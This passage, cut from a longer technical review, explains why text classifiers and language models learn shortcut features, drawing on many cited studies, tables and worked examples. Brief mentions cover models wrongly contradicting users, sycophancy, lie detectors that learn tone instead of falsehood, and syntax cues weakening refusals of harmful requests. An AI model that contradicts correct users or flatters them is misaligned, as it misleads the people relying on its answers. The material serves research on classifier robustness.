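- A core weight of 1 gives every example a margin of 1, at a squared norm of 1.
- A shortcut weight of 0.2 gives aligned examples a margin of 2, but gives the conflicting example −2. That example's own noise values form a vector of length about $\sqrt{300}\approx17.3$. Noise weights pointing in the same direction, with a norm of 3/17.3 ≈ 0.17, raise its margin to 1. The total squared norm is about 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07.

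These noise weights barely affect other examples, because each example's noise points in a different direction. The classifier therefore gives a new conflicting example a margin of about −2 and mislabels it.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is large enough, the examples that conflict with it are few enough and there are enough noise features. The classifier doesn't need more parameters than training examples for this to happen, as their model had 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

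They also prove that a linear classifier with fewer weights than examples must use only the core feature if it gives every training example the same margin. They therefore tested losses that discourage very large margins. On CivilComments, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9%. This result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, since other changes to training also raise worst-group accuracy. Toxicity is also not a perfect core feature, because annotators disagree about it.

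### Where the explanations disagree

In all these explanations, reliability alone does not decide which feature a classifier uses. A shortcut needs some other advantage, such as size or simplicity. The explanations differ in what they predict if training continues or if someone duplicates the aligned examples.

| Explanation | Two equally simple features | Much longer training | Duplicating aligned examples |
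|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical skew | The larger one dominates at first | Slow improvement | More reliance on the shortcut |
| Geometric skew | Lasting reliance is possible | No cure | No lasting effect |
| Simplicity bias | No preference | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Gradient starvation | The stronger one suppresses the weaker | No cure | Probably more reliance |
| Small weights and noise | The larger one can dominate | No cure | No lasting effect |

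Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias can't explain their result, since both of their features are linear. They also show that their data violate an assumption behind the theory of gradient starvation. The penalty on large scores that *Gradient Starvation* proposes still works on their data, and they conclude that it does so by evening out the margins.

Text experiments give some support to the idea that models slowly improve on examples where the shortcut fails. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI for 20 passes instead of the usual three or four. Accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off after about three passes, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on training examples that contradicted the overlap shortcut took more than 15 passes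 to get close to zero. Stopping when ordinary accuracy levelled off would have produced a model that relied more on overlap than one trained for longer.

Longer training can also hurt, as LaBonte and colleagues found on CivilComments with balanced classes.

Papers also disagree about how shortcut learning is affected by mini-batches, the small random samples of data on which networks usually train. According to the theory in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), computing each step from the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of mini-batches favours core features. In the XOR analysis, however, a shortcut can dominate with stochastic gradient descent too. Both results can hold because the two papers analyse different models, but neither can safely be assumed to apply to fine-tuned language models.

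### Memorising the counterexamples

Text contains many details that a classifier could use to memorize individual examples, just as it could use random noise. A formal review that praises a stout may be the only one in the training set to mention a certain brewery. A large classifier could learn to associate that brewery with "positive" and fit the review without using the opinion it expresses. It would still misclassify the next formal review full of praise.

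*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) compares training with and without example-specific noise in a simple artificial task. The shortcut was five times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Without the noise, the model first learned the shortcut and later switched to the core feature. With the noise, it memorised the examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label and failed on new ones.

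Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied how model size affects reliance on shortcuts in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. The researchers gave small groups extra weight in the loss, so that each group counted equally. On new celebrity photographs, their smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks made no errors on the training photographs, but their worst-group error on new ones was over 60%.

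The proposed reason is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In the paper's simulation, the shortcut is correct for 90% of 3,000 training examples, while the best rule using only the noisy core features would be correct for about 84%. Relying on the shortcut therefore leaves about 300 examples to memorise, compared with about 480 for the core features. When the group where the shortcut agreed with the label was the same size as the group where it conflicted, large models had the lowest worst-group error. Replacing the shortcut with noise also removed the harm from increasing model size.

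In this simulation, unlike in Puli and colleagues' task, the core features are noisy, so the shortcut adds predictive information that they lack. Memorisation can therefore keep a model relying on a shortcut whether or not the core feature is perfect.

More direct evidence comes from photographs of water birds and land birds, in which the background is the shortcut. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much training on each example affected the model's confidence in that example's label. The effect was larger for birds on the unusual background, as expected if the model had memorised them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced much of the accuracy on such training examples to a small set of neurons that had little influence on birds on the usual background.

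The 2019 result for BERT on MultiNLI looks like memorisation, since the model fitted nearly all the training examples in its worst group but did much worse on new ones. Yet larger text models do not generally do worse on rare groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger pretrained BERT models had higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. For models trained from scratch, size neither helped nor hurt.

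Tu and colleagues' results on HANS support the same conclusion. They also tested models on PAWS, which contains pairs of questions with nearly the same words but usually different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" For that test, they trained the models on a separate set of question pairs.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
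| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Larger models did better on HANS, but size made little consistent difference on PAWS, where every model did worse than chance. It is also unclear how size affects the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pretraining raised both accuracies but did not change the gap.

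These findings don't directly contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who found that increasing model size hurt worst-group accuracy when they gave small groups extra weight. Pham and colleagues used ordinary ERM, under which Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Pretraining probably matters too, because a pretrained model already represents many core features of language, so fitting the training data takes less memorisation. In image and text tasks, LaBonte and colleagues found that larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy when combined with suitable pretraining and class balancing, though increasing size sometimes still hurt.

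A text model that fits the counterexamples in its training data perfectly may not have just memorised them. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on new counterexamples rose while the model was fitting the training ones, so it must have learned something general from them.

### How words that share a label move together

Fine-tuning a language model changes the internal representations of words as well as the weights of the output layer. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, examined these changes in RoBERTa. They filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. They also filtered a set of online comments so that every comment containing "people" was toxic.

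Before and after fine-tuning, the model received single words and produced a vector, or list of numbers, for each. A word's neighbours are the words whose vectors point in the most similar directions.

| Word | Some neighbours before | Some neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| "movie" | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| "book" | store, library, craft | perfect, remarkable, crucial |
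| "people" | women, person, group | stupidity, idiots, coward |

The researchers also measured the change with a reference model trained on unfiltered reviews. They gave it the 100 nearest neighbours of "movie" from before and after fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning data was filtered, the model's predicted probability of a positive label changed by an average of 67.4 percentage points, compared with 0.09 points when the data was unfiltered. For "film", which they had not linked to a label, the change was 0.03 points even with filtered data.

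A likely reason is that the output layer can use only differences between vectors. If "movie" and "disappointing" both predict "negative", training can lower the loss by moving both words' vectors in the direction that raises the score for "negative". "Movie" then has much the same effect on the prediction as a real criticism.

The fine-tuned classifier was 95.7% accurate on reviews filtered in the same way as its training data, but only 53.3% accurate on unfiltered reviews containing "book" or "movie". A model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6% on those same reviews. When Chew and colleagues penalised changes to the pretrained parameters during fine-tuning, accuracy on the unfiltered reviews rose to 91.3%, which suggests that the movement of the vectors contributes to the failure. But this movement need not erase the core feature, since retraining only the output layer on unfiltered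 data also recovered much of the accuracy.

This case is easier to explain than the original puzzle because the filtered reviews contained no counterexamples. But "book" and "movie" also moved towards positive and negative words when only 80% or 90% of the reviews containing them had the expected label, and they moved further at 90%.

Similar changes occurred without any filtering. In SST-2, 92% of the examples containing "Spielberg" were positive. The name's neighbours included "Spiegel" and "Goldberg" before fine-tuning, and "exquisite" and "remarkable" afterwards. As with the single-word tests of ALBERT, the results may not carry over to full sentences.

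## Which feature does a classifier learn when the data cannot tell two apart?

In the skewed beer reviews, 500 bias-conflicting examples raise the training loss of a classifier that relies on style. If the training set had none, it would consist of 5,000 casual positive reviews and 5,000 formal negative ones. Style and opinion would then be fully confounded, meaning that they agree on every training example, and the bias strength would be 1.

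### Four rules with the same loss

With two filled cells of equal size, the average training loss is

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12 L_{\text{casual positive}}(\theta)+\tfrac12 L_{\text{formal negative}}(\theta)$$

Neither term depends on how the classifier handles formal praise or casual complaints. At least four simple rules classify the two filled cells correctly, and any rule that does so can bring the loss close to zero.

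| Predict "positive" if the review is... | Filled cells | Casual complaints | Formal praise | Accuracy in the empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 100% | Negative | Positive | 100% |
| Casual | 100% | Positive | Negative | 0% |
| Both favourable and casual | 100% | Negative | Negative | 50% |
| Either favourable or casual | 100% | Positive | Positive | 50% |

More reviews from the same source would not help with training or testing, because the rules differ only in the empty cells. Distinguishing the rules requires writing or collecting reviews that belong in those cells. The two cells also need separate scores, because a classifier that follows one of the last two rules is always right in one cell and always wrong in the other, and its overall score of 50% would look like guessing.

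When the data allow several rules, the classifier's tendency to learn one over the others is called an inductive bias. It depends on the network's design, its pretraining and the way gradient descent favours larger or simpler features.

Researchers have created this situation with *Bias in Bios*, a collection of real professional biographies used to train classifiers to identify each person's profession. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, and a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender. A perfect classifier's answers would match gender only half the time on that test set. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), a classifier trained on such confounded data reached 88.5% accuracy on profession and matched gender 54.0% of the time, but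 only after researchers removed internal features linked to gender. The researchers knew that the task was to identify profession rather than gender, but the training data did not contain that information.

### Detecting a feature and using it

A model can only base its rule on features it can detect, but it doesn't necessarily use every feature it can detect. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 20 artificial tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a surface feature. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither property. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties.

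The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the standard RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They first tested whether each model could learn each feature when only that feature predicted the label. Most could, even after little pretraining. When both a surface feature and a grammatical feature predicted the label, the 12 models mostly relied on the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base used the grammatical feature with some regularity, and it still often relied on the surface feature.

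What the models learned also depended on which surface feature was available. Most of them relied on grammar rather than sentence length, but they strongly favoured capitalisation over grammar.

Other studies link the choice to how easily a network can extract each feature. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), when several features predict the label equally well, training tends to strengthen the one easiest to decode from the untrained network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that classifiers used an easy and a hard feature about equally when both were weak predictors, but relied heavily on the easy one when both were strong, and full confounding is the extreme case of two strong predictors.

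### A rating for each feature

An August 2026 study tests whether a single number per feature can predict which feature a classifier will learn. A researcher designed the experiments, and an automated AI research system carried out much of the work.

The study covers 37 features, each with two values. They include the language of a passage (Spanish or English), whether it contains code, whether its tone is emotional, whether it contains a planted word, and whether it makes false claims. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 had four usable combinations of values. For each of these pairs, the researcher trained classifiers on two combinations that differed in both features and tested them on the other two, then repeated the experiment with the correlation reversed, which gave 1,326 contests between features.

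Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The prompt contained only the question of whether a passage belonged to category X or Y, so the label names gave no hint about the task. When the two classes were Spanish code and English prose, the fine-tuned model learned to sort new passages by language rather than by whether they were code or prose.

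The study compares fine-tuning with linear probes. A probe leaves the language model unchanged and fits a linear classifier to its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a passage. The main probe uses activations averaged over the whole passage.

To score a contest between features $A$ and $B$, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average log-odds of the answer that $A$ implies in the two held-out cells. The score is their mean, and the study models it as a difference between two strengths:

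$$d_{AB}=\frac{m_1+m_2}{2}\approx s_A-s_B$$

A positive score means that the classifier followed $A$. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the classifier will follow, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a match. If a formal tone had a strength of 5 and lying a strength of 1, the predicted log-odds would be 4 in favour of tone, which is odds of about 55 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Adding the same amount to every strength would not change the predictions.

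To check the ratings, the researcher fitted them to all pairs but one and predicted the result for the pair left out.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on held-out pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Held-out pairs with the winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, how often A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The results are strong for such a simple model, but each feature in a held-out pair had already taken part in many other contests. The test therefore shows that the ratings work for new pairings of known features, but not that anyone could predict a new feature's fine-tuning strength without first running some contests.

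The ratings also give little information about rules that combine both features, because averaging the two cells can hide a difference between them. But the cells usually gave similar results. The median gap between them was 1.3 in log-odds, while clear wins typically scored 5 to 20.

### Why the probe is more predictable

A short calculation explains much of the probe's behaviour. Suppose that feature $A$ moves a passage's average activations by the vector $+a$ or $-a$, depending on its value, and that $B$ moves them by $+b$ or $-b$. The two training classes then have their centres at $a+b$ and $-a-b$, and a simple probe scores passages along the line between them, in the direction $a+b$. A held-out passage with the first value of $A$ and the second value of $B$ sits at $a-b$. Its score is

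$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b)=\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2$$

When the two features favor different labels, the classifier follows the one with the longer vector, because a feature's strength is the square of its vector's length. If the lengths were 3 and 2, the score would be 9 − 4 = 5. Real activations are not exactly additive, but the size of a feature's effect on them predicted its strength in the probe well.

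A feature's effect on the average activations predicted how strongly fine-tuned models would learn it less well than it predicted the results for probes. A planted random string hardly changes the average over a passage, yet fine-tuned models learned such strings far more readily than that small change would suggest. The probe and fine-tuning rankings of the 37 features had a correlation of 0.63, so a probe takes less compute but is only a rough guide to what fine-tuning will learn.

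### Weak features and named features

The strongest features included language and leetspeak (spelling that replaces some letters with digits), both of which are visible throughout a passage. The weakest included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) and a writer's references to being an AI.

In one contest, the training data confounded lying with emotional language. A developer who trained a lie detector on such data would get a classifier that detects tone instead. The classifier in the contest labelled a true but emotional passage "emotional", with log-odds of 10.4, and a flat passage "not emotional", with log-odds of 5.6, although every sentence in the flat passage was false. If both passages were typical of their cells, the score would be 8.0 in favour of tone, or odds of about 3,000 to 1.

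Part of the reason may be that a small model doesn't know enough facts to recognise many lies. The larger-model results are consistent with this. Fine-tuning made all the safety-relevant features stronger in Qwen3.6-27B than in the small model. The harmful-advice feature gained a lot and the others gained less, so most of them remained comparatively weak.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt often helped fine-tuning. For example, one prompt told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt, naming a feature moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it in the large majority of cases, including most of those in which the classifier had relied more on the other feature. This shift does not always make the classifier rely mainly on the named feature, and naming some of the strongest features moved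 the classifier away from them. In the 27B model, naming worked even when the feature was lying.

The output of the probe averaged over the passage barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. Naming therefore seems to change how the model answers more than how it represents the text. Making the weaker feature more intense had a similarly uneven effect, moving the fine-tuned classifier by 3.7 in log-odds on average and the probe by 0.22.

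### Where the ratings fail

For most pairs, reversing the correlation made little difference to which feature the model learned, but there were clear exceptions, so strength is not all that matters. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the classes were confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when they were confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones. For sycophancy and hedging, reversing the correlation also changed which feature it learned. These changes occurred almost only with fine-tuning, and the researcher could not find a rule that predicted them.

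Results were also unreliable when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs gave the same answer to nearly every passage, and repeating the training sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models differed on HANS after training on the same examples. Probes and fine-tuning agreed less when there were six confounded features instead of two.

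The order of the features is similar across models. On 100 pairs, the probe ranking correlated at 0.98–0.99 with the rankings from four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82–0.92.

The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one of the study's conclusions was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The researcher worried most about the generated passages, which they had only spot-checked. Nobody had reviewed the code in detail. A language model asked to write an "emotional" or "hedged" passage may exaggerate the trait, so the strengths could differ in text that people write for their own purposes.

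### Sentence structure and subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, confounded a prompt's grammatical structure with its topic, two features that developers rarely check. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work, and wrote each kind of fact with its own sequence of parts of speech. In one template, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 such examples.

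In-domain tests kept the usual structure for each kind of fact, and cross-domain tests used the structure of another kind. The researchers also replaced words with synonyms or paraphrases, which preserved the meaning, or with antonyms or random words of the same grammatical type, which did not. The table shows in-domain accuracy followed by cross-domain accuracy for the instruction-tuned models.

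| Wording | 1B parameters | 7B parameters | 13B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when a familiar wording came from the wrong domain, and fell most for the largest model. Larger models were better at in-domain paraphrases, but the 13B model lost most of that advantage when the domain changed. Replacing words with their antonyms barely changed in-domain accuracy, so the models were not relying much on what those words meant. But they needed the sentence to make some sense, because accuracy was low when random words filled the same structure.

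The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues used neutral templates that did not name the relation, to avoid giving away the subject, so sentence structure was one of the few clues to what answer was expected. If the only information given is that Paris has an "established relationship" with something, in a sentence pattern that had always preceded a genre, an answer other than "France" is somewhat reasonable.

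Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not fine-tuned, using prompt templates from a public instruction-tuning collection. On a sentiment task with synonyms, accuracy fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. It stayed at 33% for Llama 4 Maverick. Only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these data.

The method also makes a drop likely whatever the cause. It counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model had answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. A model will usually do better on a close variant of a prompt it got right than on a variant of one it got wrong. The fine-tuning experiment, in which the researchers controlled the link between structure and subject, is therefore better evidence. They also found that such links can make a model refuse harmful requests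 less reliably.

Newer models have related problems. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble the data for later training stages from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that a collection's accidental features can become triggers for that behaviour. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. GPT-5.1 turned an ordinary list of suggestions for different kinds of weather into Python code, perhaps because the sentences began with "if".

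Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that kept adjusting its prompts to provoke more failures. Of the 75 prompts it produced for each model and behaviour, 52% made Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, compared with 9% for the larger Opus 4.5. These figures come from a search for failures, so they are not error rates in normal use. The cause in commercial models is a guess because their training data are not public. For Tülu 3, an open model with published data, the researchers traced many failures to particular patterns in the data and removed some of the data to test the link.

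### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

In in-context learning, a language model classifies text from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. A prompt has room for far fewer examples than a training set, so it is easy to accidentally choose examples that fit two rules.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, deliberately wrote prompts whose examples fit two labelling rules. In one, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. In January 2023, they tested GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned version of it on reviews where the two rules give different labels, such as praise for a restaurant, and counted how often the answers followed each rule.

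Both models strongly favoured sentiment over alternatives such as topic, length or final punctuation. Neither had a clear preference in toxicity detection, and the two differed in NLI. This table shows how often their answers followed an alternative feature instead of entailment. The last two columns show the results when the researchers tried to steer the instruction-tuned model towards the alternative, either by describing it in an instruction or by replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words.

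| Alternative to entailment | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned | With an instruction | With meaningful labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% | 70.7% | 95.5% |
| Government text or telephone speech | 89.1% | 39.5% | 80.8% | 97.7% |
| Length of hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Negation in hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% | 63.4% | 33.8% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 36.0% |

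Instruction tuning moved the model towards entailment in all five cases, possibly because the tuning had included similar tasks. Describing the intended feature worked well for genre but had little effect on length or overlap. For the original GPT-3, instructions had almost no effect on average. In the 2026 feature-strength study, naming a feature could also influence the choice but did not guarantee it.

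*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) extended these results to other models, using examples in which one class was always short and the other long. Models with up to 8 billion parameters did worse on test texts whose length did not match their class. The effect generally appeared with about eight examples and grew with more, but it did not change consistently with model size. Length had only a weak influence on GPT-3 when sentiment also separated the classes, but Schoch and Ji's clearest results come from harder tasks, including HANS, where the models may have had no good alternative to length.

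Ambiguity still matters for much larger models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports that Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters were more accurate when the examples in the prompt fit only the intended rule than when they fit more than one rule.

The rule a model follows can also change suddenly during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo 3, another open model family. In one prompt, the answers to a series of sums happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model could either do the arithmetic or continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of the test sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary tasks with examples in the prompt stayed stable.

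Similar swings occurred when all the example statements were obviously true or obviously false, so that the rules "sounds true" and "is true" gave the same labels. The test statements included surprising facts, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Larger models followed the intended rule more often, but they also switched back and forth on harder tasks.

Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for general rules and for shallow patterns compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent pretraining data determine which prevail. In a small follow-up, they continued pretraining on data selected to favour one rule or the other in the counting task, and the model followed the favoured rule more consistently. This supports the idea that the data matter but doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason.

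These swings complicate the earlier finding that more pretraining gradually strengthens the preference for grammatical features. Warstadt and colleagues compared separate models at a few widely spaced amounts of pretraining, so they could not have seen a preference disappear and return within one run. Because of these swings, two versions of a model with the same ordinary accuracy may learn different rules from the same ambiguous examples.

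## How does test behaviour change as the training bias gets stronger?

When the core feature and the shortcut agree on every training example, a classifier has no reason in the data to prefer the core feature. Bias-conflicting examples, where the two disagree, provide a reason, but if these examples are rare enough, the shortcut still predicts the label better. Even a predictor that used its evidence optimally would therefore switch to the shortcut once the bias was strong enough.

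### Where an ideal predictor switches

Suppose that two labels are equally common and that the core evidence in a text points to the correct one 85% of the time. The shortcut points to the correct label with probability $p$, the bias strength. The two are independent given the label, so the core evidence is just as reliable when the shortcut is wrong as when it is right. If they point to different labels, Bayes' rule gives these odds in favour of the core evidence:

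$$\frac{0.85}{0.15}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The odds in favour of the core evidence are about 1.4 when $p=0.8$, so the ideal predictor follows the core evidence. When $p=0.9$, the odds are about 0.6, so the predictor follows the shortcut. The switch comes at $p=0.85$, where the core evidence and the shortcut are equally reliable.

Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples falls from 85% to 0% in a single step when the bias strength $p$ crosses the threshold. Average accuracy stays at 85% up to the threshold and equals $p$ above it. Raising $p$ from 0.84 to 0.86 therefore raises average accuracy by one point but lowers accuracy on conflicting examples by 85 points.

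### Why real curves are smoother and can bend earlier

Real texts are not all equally clear. To include this, let the core evidence be a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $+\mu$ for positive texts and $-\mu$ for negative ones. With $\mu\approx1.04$, its sign is still right 85% of the time, but values near zero are weak evidence and large values are strong evidence. The ideal predictor now uses the shortcut to settle the unclear cases. Its accuracy on conflicting examples is

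$$\Phi\left(\mu-\frac{1}{2\mu}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Bias strength | Average, equally clear texts | Conflicting, equally clear texts | Average, varying clarity | Conflicting, varying clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 85% | 89% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0% | 93% | 49% |
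| 0.95 | 95% | 0% | 96% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0% | 99% | 12% |

Accuracy on conflicting examples now falls gradually once the bias strength exceeds 0.5, rather than dropping all at once at a threshold. The predictor still classifies some of these examples correctly at bias strengths well above the old threshold, because the content of a clear text can still outweigh the shortcut.

Training can bend the curve earlier still, because a network may learn the shortcut first. With $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ as the strengths of the spurious and core features, the condition for this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* is

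$$\beta_s(2p-1)>\beta_c$$

A spurious feature twice as strong as the core feature meets this condition when $p$ exceeds 0.75, and one five times as strong meets it when $p$ exceeds 0.6. The condition covers only the early stages of training, but the spurious feature can keep its lead if the classifier then overfits to the counterexamples, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also describes.

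The threshold also depends on how well the classifier can use the core evidence, and it may not be able to use all the evidence in the text. For example, when Grunenwald and colleagues added 20% label noise, their inserted word agreed with 70% of the labels in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, so it was only about as reliable as the core feature. The classifier still followed the word, probably because it could not recognise the core feature perfectly.

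### Seven shortcuts with adjustable strength

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, the 2024 benchmark that the beer-review example comes from, varies the strength of a shortcut directly. Zhou and colleagues built seven kinds of shortcut into three datasets: Yelp reviews with one to five stars, online comments labelled with one of four emotions, and beer reviews rated for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

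| Shortcut | What varies with the label | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single term | Whether "honestly" opens one of the sentences | Yelp, emotions |
| Synonym | Whether one of 15 similar phrases does, such as "frankly speaking" | Yelp, emotions |
| Category | Whether an added opening sentence names a country or a city | Yelp, emotions |
| Register | Whether the text is formal or casual | Yelp, emotions |
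| Author | Whether the text imitates Shakespeare or Hemingway | Yelp, emotions |
| Concept occurrence | Whether the added comments concern aroma or appearance | Beer |
| Concept correlation | How favourable the added comments on aroma are | Beer |

On Yelp, the base probability of inserting "honestly" is 0% for one-star reviews, then 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for two to five stars. For the four emotions, it is 0% for neutral, 33.3% for amusement, 66.7% for joy and 100% for excitement. The training sets multiply these probabilities by a strength setting $\lambda$ of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. The other shortcuts work the same way, except for concept correlation, where $\lambda$ is the probability that the aroma comments have the same rating as the palate comments. The ordinary test always uses $\lambda=1$, and the reversed test reverses the probabilities, so that every one-star review contains "honestly"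 and no five-star review does.

The next table shows how many percentage points lower BERT's accuracy was on the reversed test than on the ordinary one, averaged over five runs.

| Shortcut and dataset | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term, Yelp | 2.8 | 8.5 | 27.0 |
| Synonym, Yelp | 1.9 | 4.9 | 18.7 |
| Category, Yelp | 4.9 | 8.1 | 26.9 |
| Register, Yelp | 4.1 | 9.6 | 19.3 |
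| Author, Yelp | 7.2 | 11.6 | 27.1 |
| Single term, emotions | 5.5 | 30.8 | 71.2 |
| Synonym, emotions | 3.0 | 7.6 | 40.8 |
| Category, emotions | 5.3 | 12.8 | 57.8 |
| Register, emotions | 12.6 | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Author, emotions | 18.6 | 36.3 | 55.0 |
| Concept occurrence, beer | 2.6 | 5.5 | 12.4 |
| Concept correlation, beer | 2.5 | 5.6 | 21.7 |

The gap grew with $\lambda$ in every row. Because the tests stayed the same, the growth must come from what BERT learned. For the category shortcut, it learned the category rather than specific names, since the countries and cities in the tests did not appear in the training data. However, the rows do not give a fair ranking of the shortcuts, because their training sets differ in size. The emotions set has only 1,619 texts, and the Yelp sets for the two style shortcuts have 4,500 instead of 9,500.

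### What the strength setting changes

The setting $\lambda$ differs from the bias strength $p$. On Yelp, 40% of the reviews containing "honestly" have five stars whether $\lambda$ is 0.6 or 1.0, because the multiplier cancels out. However, $\lambda$ does change how often the word appears and how informative its absence is. The word's absence rules out five stars when $\lambda=1$, but 40% of five-star reviews lack the word when $\lambda=0.6$.

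A rule that used only the presence or absence of "honestly" could get at most 32%, 36% or 40% of the star ratings right at the three settings. BERT scored roughly 61% on reviews without any inserted word after training at $\lambda=0.6$, so the opinion in a review is a much better guide on its own than the shortcut at all three settings. But BERT can combine the two, and the shortcut helps it decide between neighbouring ratings. If a review's wording suggests four or five stars equally, the absence of "honestly" is enough to decide between them when $\lambda=1$. In the reversed test, the same inference gives the wrong rating for every such five-star review.

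At the strongest setting, the training data also contains no one-star reviews with the word and no five-star reviews without it. These two kinds of review make up 40% of the reversed Yelp test. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.8 puts about 380 five-star reviews without the word into the training data, which may explain much of the fall in the gap from 27.0 to 8.5 points.

At $\lambda=0.6$, BERT relied on the shortcut word "honestly" much less than an ideal predictor would. One-star reviews never contain the word in training, even at this setting, so an ideal predictor would never give one star to a review containing it and would get every one-star review in the reversed test wrong. BERT's accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. A trained classifier's curve can therefore bend later than the ideal one as well as earlier.

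Zhou and colleagues confirmed the influence of the word "honestly" with SHAP, a method for estimating how much each word contributes to a prediction. In a sample of 100 Yelp reviews, "honestly" raised BERT's score for five stars much more than other words did, and its average contribution fell by about two thirds when the researchers weakened the shortcut.

### Losing the cue and reversing it

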